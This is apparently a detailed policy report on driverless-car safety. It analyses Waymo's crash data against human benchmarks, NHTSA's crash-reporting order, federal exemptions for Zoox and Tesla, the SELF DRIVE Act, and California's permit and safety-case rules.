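Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same metropolitan areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. The rate ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), or 68% fewer crashes per mile. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, which is very close to Waymo's own figure but is based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

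Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, which is too little data to conclude much. The researchers also found no clear advantage around cyclists, but that comparison was based on only three crashes.

The choice of benchmark matters a lot in San Francisco, where Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the IIHS benchmark covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time.

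Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a car in downtown San Francisco should be compared with other cars there, but it depends more on modeling. Waymo's rate in the city is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The IIHS comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. Both comparisons favor Waymo, but the 90% figure is much less certain than the conclusion that its rate is lower.

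The study is also less independent than it may look. It relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote, and two of its authors had previously worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for such comparisons. Still, the difference would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage about threefold or hidden two thirds of its reportable crashes. Neither seems plausible for a company that faces federal penalties for failing to report.

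These findings do not show that other companies' driverless cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier comparison with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, found a lower crash rate for Waymo but a significantly higher one for Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023. IIHS could not calculate rates for Zoox or other developers because they do not publish the necessary mileage data.

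### Evidence from insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the insurer of the driver they blame. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers from comparable areas, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

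Claims also partly reflect fault, which crash rates ignore. Waymo's advantage is larger in liability claims than in crashes overall, which is consistent with other drivers causing most of its remaining crashes.

Waymo's cars are newer than average and have better brakes and safety equipment, but this explains very little of the gap. The study also compared them with recent human-driven models, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

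The insurance trade association NAMIC still wants credible data on how often losses occur, what causes them and how much they cost before its members price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. Insurers must consider the size of claims as well as their number, and a minor bump can destroy an expensive sensor. The Swiss Re study covers less than a tenth of the distance Waymo has now driven, so a much larger study is now possible.

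### Why the evidence on deaths is weak

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles is a small sample. Americans have died in crashes at a rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rate of 1.2, one would expect about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered:

271.3 million × 1.2 / 100 million = 3.3

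With an average that low, the number of deaths could usually fall anywhere from zero to seven by chance alone. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths about 4% of the time. If Waymo's true death rate were half the human rate, Waymo would need to drive roughly 1.3 billion miles to have a better-than-even chance of demonstrating the difference.

The national rate is also a poor match, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS data are a closer match, with 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect about six of Waymo's cars to have been in a fatal crash.

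Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal unless police reports are missing. With six fatal crashes expected, three or fewer would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not persuasive. Zero or one would be much stronger evidence. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths.

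Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids the mistakes people make, but reconstructions of human drivers' crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

### Objections to the comparison

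The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a robotaxi "safe", and that it is legitimate to ask how it compares with how well a person could drive. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly. Comparing Waymo with careful drivers would certainly shrink its advantage. But to eliminate its advantage in injury crashes, those drivers would need to have them less than a fifth as often as the average, which seems unlikely.

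Empty cars create a different bias, because there are fewer people to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed had nobody inside. The airbag results largely avoid this bias, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which airbags deployed also fell by 82%. These results need no correction for unreported crashes either, which arguably makes them the most trustworthy of Waymo's headline figures.

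However, empty cars add traffic. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles are driven empty, so a five-mile trip can involve almost ten miles of driving. Compared with a passenger driving the same five miles in their own car, a reduction of 82% per mile becomes roughly 65% per trip. The per-trip reduction is still large, and it is more relevant to a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries on its streets. It would be smaller if people took robotaxis instead of the bus.

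### The Standing General Order

Most of these comparisons depend on crash reports that NHTSA collects under its Standing General Order. The agency issued the order in 2021 to learn promptly of crashes that might reveal a defect. It covers crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company must therefore still report a crash if its software shut down at the last moment.

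The current version took effect on June 16, 2025. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a robotaxi company has five days to report a crash if:

- someone dies or goes to hospital;
- a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing.

The company must report other crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that threshold, it must report a crash only if its car hit another vehicle or object, or was the only vehicle involved. This excludes many cases in which another driver gently bumps a robotaxi, which rarely help NHTSA find defects. It also makes crash totals from before and after the change not comparable.

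The 2025 amendment also loosened the rules for Level 2 cars. Their makers no longer have to report a crash merely because a car needed towing. Consumer Reports criticized this change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue collecting the reports for another three years. It had received 14 public comments, many of them requests for changes, but it kept the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require mileage figures because the order is "an early-warning mechanism" for defects and was not designed for comparing companies. It refused to add near misses because of the extra work for industry, and argued that independent verification would delay the reports.

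*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws a similar distinction between monitoring incidents and comparing risks. The distinction is fair, but people will still use this data to compare risks because there is no other national source of data on robotaxi crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion", as Walford (2026) reported in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*.

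NHTSA's case against requiring companies to report mileage looks particularly weak. Every robotaxi company must already know how far its cars drive, and Waymo publishes the figure voluntarily. Requiring reports of near misses would be harder, because companies would first need a common definition of a near miss.

In a letter published in June, Senator Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut urged NHTSA to require reporting of mileage, fleet sizes and the data behind any public safety claim (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They pointed to Tesla's claims about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its Level 2 product. Tesla had compared crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag with crashes in the general fleet that required a tow truck. Many crashes too mild to set off an airbag still require a tow, so this made Tesla's cars look safer than a like-for-like comparison would have.

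The senators also objected that Tesla routinely withholds crash details as confidential business information. The order lets companies request confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. The descriptions matter most for research because the IIHS method requires them.

### What crash rates leave out

A robotaxi can cause a crash without touching anything. If one stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its published rate because the police data for human drivers also omits vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison with human drivers consistent, but it omits a risk that could be greater for robotaxis if they stop in unusual places more often than people do.

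Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways, and Nusca mentioned this finding alongside the company's 82% and 95% reductions. Both can be true because a car can have an excellent record on city streets and still handle a closed freeway lane badly.

Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to collect reports of blocked ambulances, sudden stops and traffic violations such as passing a stopped school bus, and California has begun to require some data of this kind. Passengers can also be harmed without a collision. Yarin and Anand (2026) draw on their experience running safety programs at Lyft to argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that protecting the people a ride affects is a separate discipline from avoiding crashes.

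The most serious gap concerns faults that a whole fleet shares. Waymo combines its miles from every software version, since separating them would leave too little data for firm conclusions. But passengers ride in cars running the current version, and a good average over several years is weak evidence that an update the company installed last week is safe.

Waymo would probably notice within weeks if an update doubled its rate of injury crashes. It now drives about 6 million miles a week, so at its average rate it should have about 16 injury crashes in four weeks, and at double that rate it would have about 32. An update that doubled the rate of serious crashes could go undetected for months, because at the average rate Waymo would have only one about every 15 weeks.

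For this reason, Waymo uses a safety case rather than crash statistics to decide whether new software is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Crash data provide a check on that judgment after the cars are on the road.

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, argued in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* for judging the technology on millions of miles of data instead of "a single viral video". That approach is good for estimating how often robotaxis crash, but it can miss defects. A video of one car driving past a stopped school bus may show what thousands of others would do in the same place.

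## Federal rules for vehicles built without a driver

Before a driverless car goes on the road, the federal government relies almost entirely on the manufacturer's judgment that it is safe. NHTSA plans to write a test of how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives, but so far it has made more progress in removing requirements that assume a human driver.

### Self-certification

A company that sells a car in the United States must attach a label declaring that the car meets every federal standard that applies to it. The company decides what testing it needs to do before making that declaration. NHTSA buys some models and tests them later, and it can penalize a company that had reason to know its declaration was false. In Europe, an authority normally approves the model before anyone can buy it.

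Self-certification works reasonably well for requirements that anyone can measure. The federal brake standard, for example, requires a car traveling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 meters, which a manufacturer can check on a test track. Federal law requires standards to be "objective," meaning roughly that the manufacturer and NHTSA would get the same result.

No comparable federal test exists for driving, so a company can certify a car with good brakes, lights and airbags whatever the quality of its ADS. No federal official has to check before sale that the car can, for example, recognize a stopped school bus. NHTSA can still seek a recall if the software turns out to be unsafe, and some states may refuse the car a permit.

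Waymo's cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so the hardware standards have caused the company little difficulty. The standards are a much bigger obstacle for Zoox and Tesla, which designed vehicles without manual controls.

### The Zoox exemption

Federal law lets NHTSA exempt a vehicle from particular standards. One way to qualify is to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one and that an exemption would serve the public interest. The law caps exemptions of this kind at 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox received an exemption for the maximum number and duration on July 30, 2026, under what Holland & Knight called a "new, adaptable oversight structure". It was the first exemption for commercial robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026).

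Zoox first tried to operate without an exemption from the federal standards. In 2022 it certified that its vehicle already met them, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim. The agency closed the case in August 2025, after Zoox agreed to stop describing the vehicle as compliant. NHTSA also granted a narrower exemption for demonstrations, so Zoox could offer free rides while it waited for permission to operate commercially.

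Zoox had to persuade NHTSA in advance and accept conditions. Waymo needed no such permission because its cars have steering wheels, even though its software does the same job. The level of federal scrutiny before a robotaxi carries paying passengers therefore depends on whether the car has manual controls, which has little to do with how well it drives itself.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab also has no pedals or steering wheel. The missing brake pedal may be the bigger problem, because the federal standards require one. They don't require a steering wheel, although they contain some indirect references to one, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for driverless vehicles, but Fischer still listed the brake standard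 among the unfinished rulemakings in September.

Tesla already carries passengers in Cybercabs. Fischer's account of the exemption program covers Zoox and a pending application for a driverless shuttle but mentions nothing from Tesla, which suggests that the company was relying on its own certification. Whether the Cybercab complies is a separate question from how well it drives, and any investigation of compliance has to begin with Tesla's reasons for thinking that a car without a brake pedal can meet the standard.

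If NHTSA concluded that the car did not comply, Tesla would have to fix it, obtain an exemption, or persuade the agency that the fault was inconsequential to safety. The Zoox case ended in an exemption, and it would be awkward for NHTSA to punish a company harshly for breaking a rule that the agency wants to abolish. But an exemption might not suit Tesla for long, because it would be capped at 2,500 vehicles a year and Texas alone has registered 1,107 Cybercabs.

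### Removing pedals, mirrors and other controls

Morrison said NHTSA wants to keep the performance requirements but "get rid of the design-restricting elements". A driverless car would presumably still have to stop within the same distance, with software applying the brakes. The test procedure will also need to change, because a person currently presses the brake pedal.

NHTSA is also revising its standards on dashboard controls, gearshifts, lamps, tires, stability control, occupant protection and rear visibility. The first revisions, which Morrison announced at the National AV Safety Forum in March 2026, cover gearshifts and windshield defrosting and wiping, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). The agency explained that its stability control standard "assumes the presence of a human driver using a steering wheel", according to the law firm Sidley.

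Most of this is hard to object to. An ADS, for example, has no use for a rear-view mirror. Removing the brake pedal and steering wheel is more complicated, because people sometimes need them. On Nueces Street in Austin, a police officer cleared the way for ambulances by getting into a Waymo and driving it into a garage. He could not have done that with a Zoox or a Cybercab, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

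A manufacturer could provide another way to move a stalled car, such as a low-speed control that firefighters can operate from outside. NHTSA has not announced a requirement for one. It plans to cover emergency crews, remote operations and software updates when it revises its 2017 guidance, but the guidance will be voluntary.

### The planned standard for driving

NHTSA's more ambitious project is a standard for how automated vehicles drive. The agency intends to identify the "behavioral competencies" that an automated driving system must have, and tests to measure them. Morrison wants the tests to be objective enough that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes.

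A test precise enough to give the same result every time covers only a small part of driving. If NHTSA required a car to stop for a school bus on a test track, the Waymo that drove around a school bus in Atlanta in 2025 might well have succeeded, because it stopped first. Testers could make the car wait longer and vary the scene, but developers would learn the range of variations and could tune their software to it. A requirement to "respond appropriately" to school buses would cover far more situations, but two competent engineers could disagree about whether a car had met it.

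Software updates make certification harder. A brake design stays much the same after it is certified, but an automated driving system changes with every release, and one release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. NHTSA will have to decide which updates require a company to repeat the tests.

Officials hope to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. They must first publish an advance notice asking for comments, and then a proposed rule. In September 2026 they were still preparing the advance notice. The first Trump administration published an advance notice in December 2020, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), but no standard followed.

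The automatic emergency braking rule is a somewhat more encouraging precedent. NHTSA completed it about two and a half years after Congress ordered it, but gave manufacturers until 2029 to comply. If the driving standard follows a similar timeline, manufacturers may not have to comply until the 2030s.

The schedule also fits poorly with the agency's three-year partnership to develop performance standards, which should end about six months after the target date for the rule, though NHTSA might use interim results. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, warned against substituting the partnership for binding requirements. The concern is reasonable, since an industry standard could appear years before a federal one and reduce the pressure to finish the federal standard.

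### The National AV Strategy

On September 3, 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation published *America Leads*, its plan for automated vehicles through fiscal year 2030. The plan imposes no obligations. Its four goals are safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation and easier travel between states, and most of its specific projects were already under way.

The strategy does not change the division of authority between NHTSA and the states. A strategy document cannot give the department the power to override state laws, which Duffy asked Congress for in July.

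A federal driving standard may override some state rules even if Congress never passes a new preemption law. Under existing law, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state can keep its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. A federal test of how cars respond to emergency vehicles could therefore displace a stricter state test.

In its strategy, the department notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect, as Fischer reports. Something like this had already happened in Austin, where tickets that school district police wrote for individual cars became evidence in a national recall. The strategy gives local police a better reason to document violations, but it does not create a system for reporting violations to NHTSA.

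The department also expects automated vehicles to operate safely on today's roads, without special transmitters or sensors. It does plan to share real-time data about closures and realigned lanes on interstate highways. That could help with the construction zones that Waymo's cars have driven into, if road crews keep the data current.

The U.S. Department of Transportation contrasted its new strategy with "years of AV policy inaction" under the Biden administration in its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. That is not quite fair, because NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021, but neither administration has produced a binding standard for driving.

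### The SELF DRIVE Act and the safety case

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) on February 5, 2026. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), as introduced, would require a manufacturer to write a safety case for its ADS before selling the system or the car. The safety case would have to describe the hardware, software and operational design domain, analyze the hazards, and give the manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable performance. It would also have to explain how the car handles pedestrians, emergency crews, school buses and local traffic law. This material would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the ADS poses no "unreasonable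 risk".

The bill requires neither federal approval nor an independent audit of the safety case before the car goes on sale, although NHTSA could ask to see it. In effect, the bill extends self-certification from brakes and airbags to driving. But NHTSA can measure a stopping distance itself, whereas two manufacturers could choose different thresholds for acceptable risk and both satisfy the bill.

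A safety case would still be useful because it would force a company to set out its reasoning before an accident, and investigators could later compare that reasoning with what happened. NHTSA could also write rules on what a safety case must contain and define the competencies more strictly. The bill gives the agency until September 30, 2027, to turn the safety-case requirement into a federal standard, but if it misses the deadline, it only has to send Congress a report explaining why.

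The bill would require the manufacturer to have a safety case for each "version" of its ADS, but does not define "version". Latta's January draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), suggested optional contents for the safety case, including how the company checks software updates and reverses bad ones. He dropped these suggestions from the February bill, which seems a mistake because a software update caused Waymo's school-bus violations. Their removal also left a numbering error, so the bill refers manufacturers to the wrong paragraph for the list of competencies.

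The bill would bar federal standards from requiring manual controls in a fully driverless car if passengers had a way to make it stop safely and get out. Zoox and Tesla would no longer need exemptions for missing steering wheels or brake pedals, so the limit of 2,500 cars a year would not affect them.

Another clause would let NHTSA authorize limited commercial service in vehicles that are still being tested and do not meet the standards. The agency could cap the number of cars, their mileage or their revenue to keep a trial from becoming "de facto deployment".

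### The data repository

NHTSA would also have to create a national repository of crashes involving an ADS. The repository would replace the Standing General Order for these vehicles. It would improve on the order in one respect, because companies would have to report their mileage every quarter, which NHTSA has declined to require. But the mileage requirement would expire after five years.

The repository would be weaker in other respects. Companies would have to report a serious crash within 30 days of the crash or 10 days of learning about it, whichever is later, rather than within the current five days. A fault that thousands of cars may share could therefore go unreported for a month or more. The bill would also drop the requirement to report minor crashes.

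Latta's January draft was stricter than the February bill. It allowed 20 days, covered any crash with a police report, and required companies to disclose whether the car was outside its operational design domain. The February bill contains none of these provisions. Its deadline for the repository, September 30, 2026, has already passed.

### What states would lose

The bill would bar states and cities from prohibiting the sale of an ADS, or its introduction into interstate commerce, if the manufacturer has a safety case. States and cities also could not require companies to give them information on crashes that the repository covers. State agencies would get access to the federal data but would have to keep confidential business information secret.

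The table applies the February text to the main kinds of state law.

| State law | Could the state keep it? |
|---|---|
| Ban on selling cars that have a safety case | No |
| Duty to report serious crashes to the state | No, unless identical to the federal rule |
| Traffic law, registration, inspections and insurance | Yes |
| Congestion management | Yes |
| General consumer protection and environmental law | Yes |
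| Rules for dealers and repairs | Yes |
| Duty to report stalled cars | Probably, because a stall is not a crash |
| Permit to operate without a driver | Unclear |
| Lawsuits for negligence or defective products | Yes, with possible exceptions |

The uncertainty over permits matters most. The bill restricts laws about making and selling vehicles, and a state could argue that its permits concern only how companies use them. Waymo, for instance, does not sell its cars. But the bill also covers laws that prohibit a car's introduction into commerce "in part", and a company might argue that refusing a permit does that. Permits are missing from the list of powers that states would keep. Latta made some concession to the states by adding that list to the January draft, but courts would probably have to decide how far it went.

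The timing is also bad for the states, which would lose power over an ADS as soon as its manufacturer had a safety case, possibly before NHTSA had set any rules for what a good one contains. Strangely, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce staff's summary for members, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), did not mention preemption.

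The bill preserves liability "at common law", the rules that judges have developed, which cover most claims for negligence. A company could not defeat such a claim merely by showing that it had written a safety case. A similar clause in existing vehicle law has not protected every lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal rules had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints.

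A robotaxi company might make the same argument about its freedom to choose safety criteria. *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) would be an obstacle. The court allowed a lawsuit over a seat belt in that case because giving manufacturers a choice was not an important aim of the federal rule. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by stating that it does not intend the safety-case requirement to displace injury claims, even when the company's criteria satisfied NHTSA.

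### The arguments over the bill

The industry mainly argues that one national framework would get a life-saving technology onto the roads sooner. Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida, who chairs the subcommittee, said that the cars could save lives by reducing human error, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Waymo's crash record offers some support for this. But the bill would cover every manufacturer, including those with no comparable record, and a company could qualify with a safety case that nobody outside the company had read.

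The lobbying group behind the bill is the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox, Ford, General Motors and Uber. Tesla was not on the membership list the group gave the Senate in February. Companies that build cars without controls have an especially strong interest in the bill because the exemption cap would no longer apply to them.

States and cities object to losing authority over cars that they have to deal with when something goes wrong. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that some critics also consider the bill's data requirements insufficient. A shared federal minimum would reduce the costs that the "patchwork" of state rules imposes on companies, while still letting states require more. The industry would gain less from a minimum than from a ban on stricter rules, which helps explain why the two sides still disagree.

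Safety groups focus on the lack of review. In January, Brooks (2026) testified for the Center for Auto Safety that the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". He also objected that manufacturers could hide the details of crashes on public roads. The February bill did not fix either problem.

Unions have also resisted the bill. Many of their members drive for a living, and the Teamsters have campaigned for laws that require a human operator on board large automated vehicles. Such laws would protect jobs, and a trained operator could move a stalled vehicle or help a passenger. Requiring an operator in a small robotaxi, however, would remove most of the commercial reason for the service.

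### Trucks

Congress has made more progress on driverless trucks, through a separate bill. The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) would renew federal funding for roads and transit, and includes a framework for automated commercial vehicles, which are mostly heavy trucks and buses. A four-seat robotaxi would not normally qualify. The House transportation committee approved the bill 62–2 on May 22, 2026 (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

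The truck provisions also rely on safety cases but are stricter. A manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. Remote drivers would have to be in the United States and properly qualified, and a vehicle carrying hazardous materials or mainly children would need a human operator on board. If Congress applied the same location rule to everyone who assists a robotaxi remotely, Waymo could no longer use its staff in the Philippines.

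Critics still consider the truck framework too permissive. Safety advocates say it would allow a rapid rollout of untested vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The SELF DRIVE Act passed its subcommittee 12–11 on February 10. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had worked on it with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, but she predicted that Congress would eventually agree on a bipartisan law.

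The bill then stalled. On May 21 the full committee voted on a different measure, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). Peters and colleagues found that this measure would reform NHTSA's exemption process but contains no major provisions on automated vehicles. The committee's leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the larger transportation package later.

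Congress has not passed that package either. It extended the existing transportation programs only until December 11, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026). *To extend surface transit funding, senate leader suggests government bailout* (Planetizen, 2026) reports that Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees responsible, wants another extension through September 2027, with up to $5 billion from the Treasury to cover a shortfall. Such an extension would keep funding roads and transit but would not necessarily change the rules for automated vehicles.

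Any bill that has not become law lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. The truck provisions have a reasonable chance of returning. Representative Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to take over the House transportation committee, has said he will not start over, although reform groups have campaigned for it. The SELF DRIVE Act has much weaker prospects, because Democrats will control the House and the bill had already lost its Democratic co-sponsor.

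## How states give or refuse permission to operate

No federal official checks how well a robotaxi drives before it takes passengers, so any such check must come from a state. California requires two phases of testing and a description of the company's safety case, and officials must then judge the risk acceptable. Texas requires a set of written statements and must approve any company that supplies them. New York still requires a person behind the wheel.

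### Testing in California

California adopted its present process on April 28, 2026. A company first needs a permit to test with a trained driver in the seat. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to show that it could pay $5 million in damages and to have already tested its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it wants to use. Members of the public may ride along, but the company can't charge them.

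After 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, a company can apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat. After another 50,000 miles without a driver, it can apply for deployment, which means operating outside a testing program. The 2018 rules set no minimum mileage for either step. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver in June 2026, and six had permits to test without one. Only three had ever received a permit for driverless deployment.

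These distances are too short to tell us much about crashes. Waymo's fleet now covers 50,000 miles in about an hour and a half. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A system twice as dangerous would average 0.38 and have a 69% chance of finishing the driverless phase without an injury crash. We learn even less from the first phase, because the test driver can step in. But the miles must cover the whole operational design domain, so they should be enough to show whether a car stalls every day or can't handle a common type of junction.

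### The safety case

Approval therefore depends mainly on the safety case. At each stage the company must submit a "comprehensive description" of it, with evidence in five areas. Functional safety covers component failures. "Safety of the intended function" covers harm from a system working as designed, such as when a car can't interpret a police officer's hand signals. The other areas are artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and the daily running of the fleet.

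The description must also cover 14 topics, or explain why any that are left out do not apply. They include the expected size of the fleet, testing against hazards the company has not foreseen, maintenance, and the investigation of incidents. For remote operations, the company must give the average and maximum delay on the connection between the car and the company's staff. Senator Markey had found that this delay varied widely between companies.

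The DMV receives a description of the evidence, which may leave out the underlying test results, and the part on system design only has to cover "non-proprietary aspects". The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts. California still requires much more than the SELF DRIVE bill, under which no official would have to read a safety case before the car went on sale. The law firm Covington reports that some commenters objected that the state was demanding more than the industry's usual definition of a safety case. The DMV kept the requirement.

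### What the DMV must judge, and what it takes on trust

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets two conditions for approval. The company must have submitted all required information and certifications, and it must have "conducted testing necessary to satisfy the department" that its automated driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury ...".

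The second condition gives the DMV real power to refuse, especially since, as Covington points out, the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". But the department decides "based on the submitted information and certifications" and does not have to run its own driving test.

It can accept several important points on the company's word. The company certifies that the ADS:

- cannot operate outside its operational design domain;
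- is designed to obey state and local traffic law, except where safety requires otherwise;
- meets federal vehicle standards, or has an exemption;
- meets current industry standards for defending against cyberattacks.

The company must also certify that it is itself satisfied "that the vehicles are safe for deployment on public roads in California".

Company officials sign the supporting plans and reports under penalty of perjury, which should deter lying but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. For example, in the summer of 2025, Waymo could have certified in good faith that its cars were designed to stop for school buses.

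Once a company has its permit, it needs new approval for seven kinds of change: a different level of automation, a new type of road, an increase in top speed of more than 15 mph, a new area, a new vehicle model, different days or hours, and the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather. Each application requires an updated safety case and 25,000 more miles of testing.

This list does not include software updates, so a company can send new driving software to all its cars in the state without applying for approval. To run those cars for an extra hour in the evening, it apparently has to test for 25,000 miles first. The DMV could require companies to give notice of releases that change how the car responds to school buses, emergency crews or road closures, and to submit their test results. Requiring approval for every release would be unworkable and would delay safety fixes.

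Another gap affects companies that already held a deployment permit in April 2026, including Waymo, the largest operator. These permits do not expire, so the companies apparently have to submit a safety case to the DMV only when they next seek one of the seven changes or renew a testing permit.

### Remote staff and data reports

The new rules set different requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver, who steers or brakes the car from elsewhere, needs a DMV permit, three years with a valid license and a nearly clean driving record. A remote assistant needs only a valid license and training for each type of request. The DMV told the Assembly that a foreign license counts, so Waymo can keep using its staff in the Philippines.

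A company must describe how it sets the number of available assistants, but the rules set no minimum. In the San Francisco blackout, the shortage of staff was at least as serious as any lack of training. The DMV could ask companies to show in their safety cases that they have enough staff to handle a similar surge.

The state has also replaced its best-known safety statistic. Companies with testing permits used to report "disengagements", when the ADS switched off because of a fault or because the driver had to take over for safety. They now report system failures, hard braking, crashes, mileage and immobilizations. Companies with deployment permits must report their mileage and immobilizations every quarter and send the DMV the crash reports they file with NHTSA. They would still have to report crashes to the DMV if the federal government abolished its own requirement.

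The mileage reports give California data that NHTSA has declined to collect. Each immobilization report must state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, but the reports will omit any car that eventually drives away by itself, even if it needed advice from remote staff. That probably excludes most of the stalls in the San Francisco blackout, as well as the queue at Guadalupe Street in Austin.

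Companies stop reporting hard braking when they move from testing to deployment. This timing is strange because their fleets are about to grow and sudden braking can cause rear-end crashes.

### The fare permit

A company that wants to charge for driverless rides also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which leaves road safety to the DMV and concentrates on passengers. The company must submit a Passenger Safety Plan explaining how riders will find the right car, get help during a trip and make complaints, and how the company will respond to a hostile person inside or outside the vehicle. These measures must also work for disabled passengers.

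The California Public Utilities Commission took eight months to approve Waymo's first application, in August 2023. When a company later expands, staff can approve a revised plan without a vote of the commissioners. Staff took about six weeks to approve Waymo's expansion in 2024 and about eight weeks for the one in 2025. The next expansion, which covered San Diego and the new Ojai van, took much longer, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

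The DMV approved that expansion on November 21, 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout. Waymo applied to the commission in January, and San Diego's transit agency protested, citing the blackout and warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Commission staff replied that the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars could operate safely on public roads, and had already approved them. But they asked Waymo how it would protect riders during a major disruption and keep unaccompanied children out of its cars. They approved the plan on August 14, 2026.

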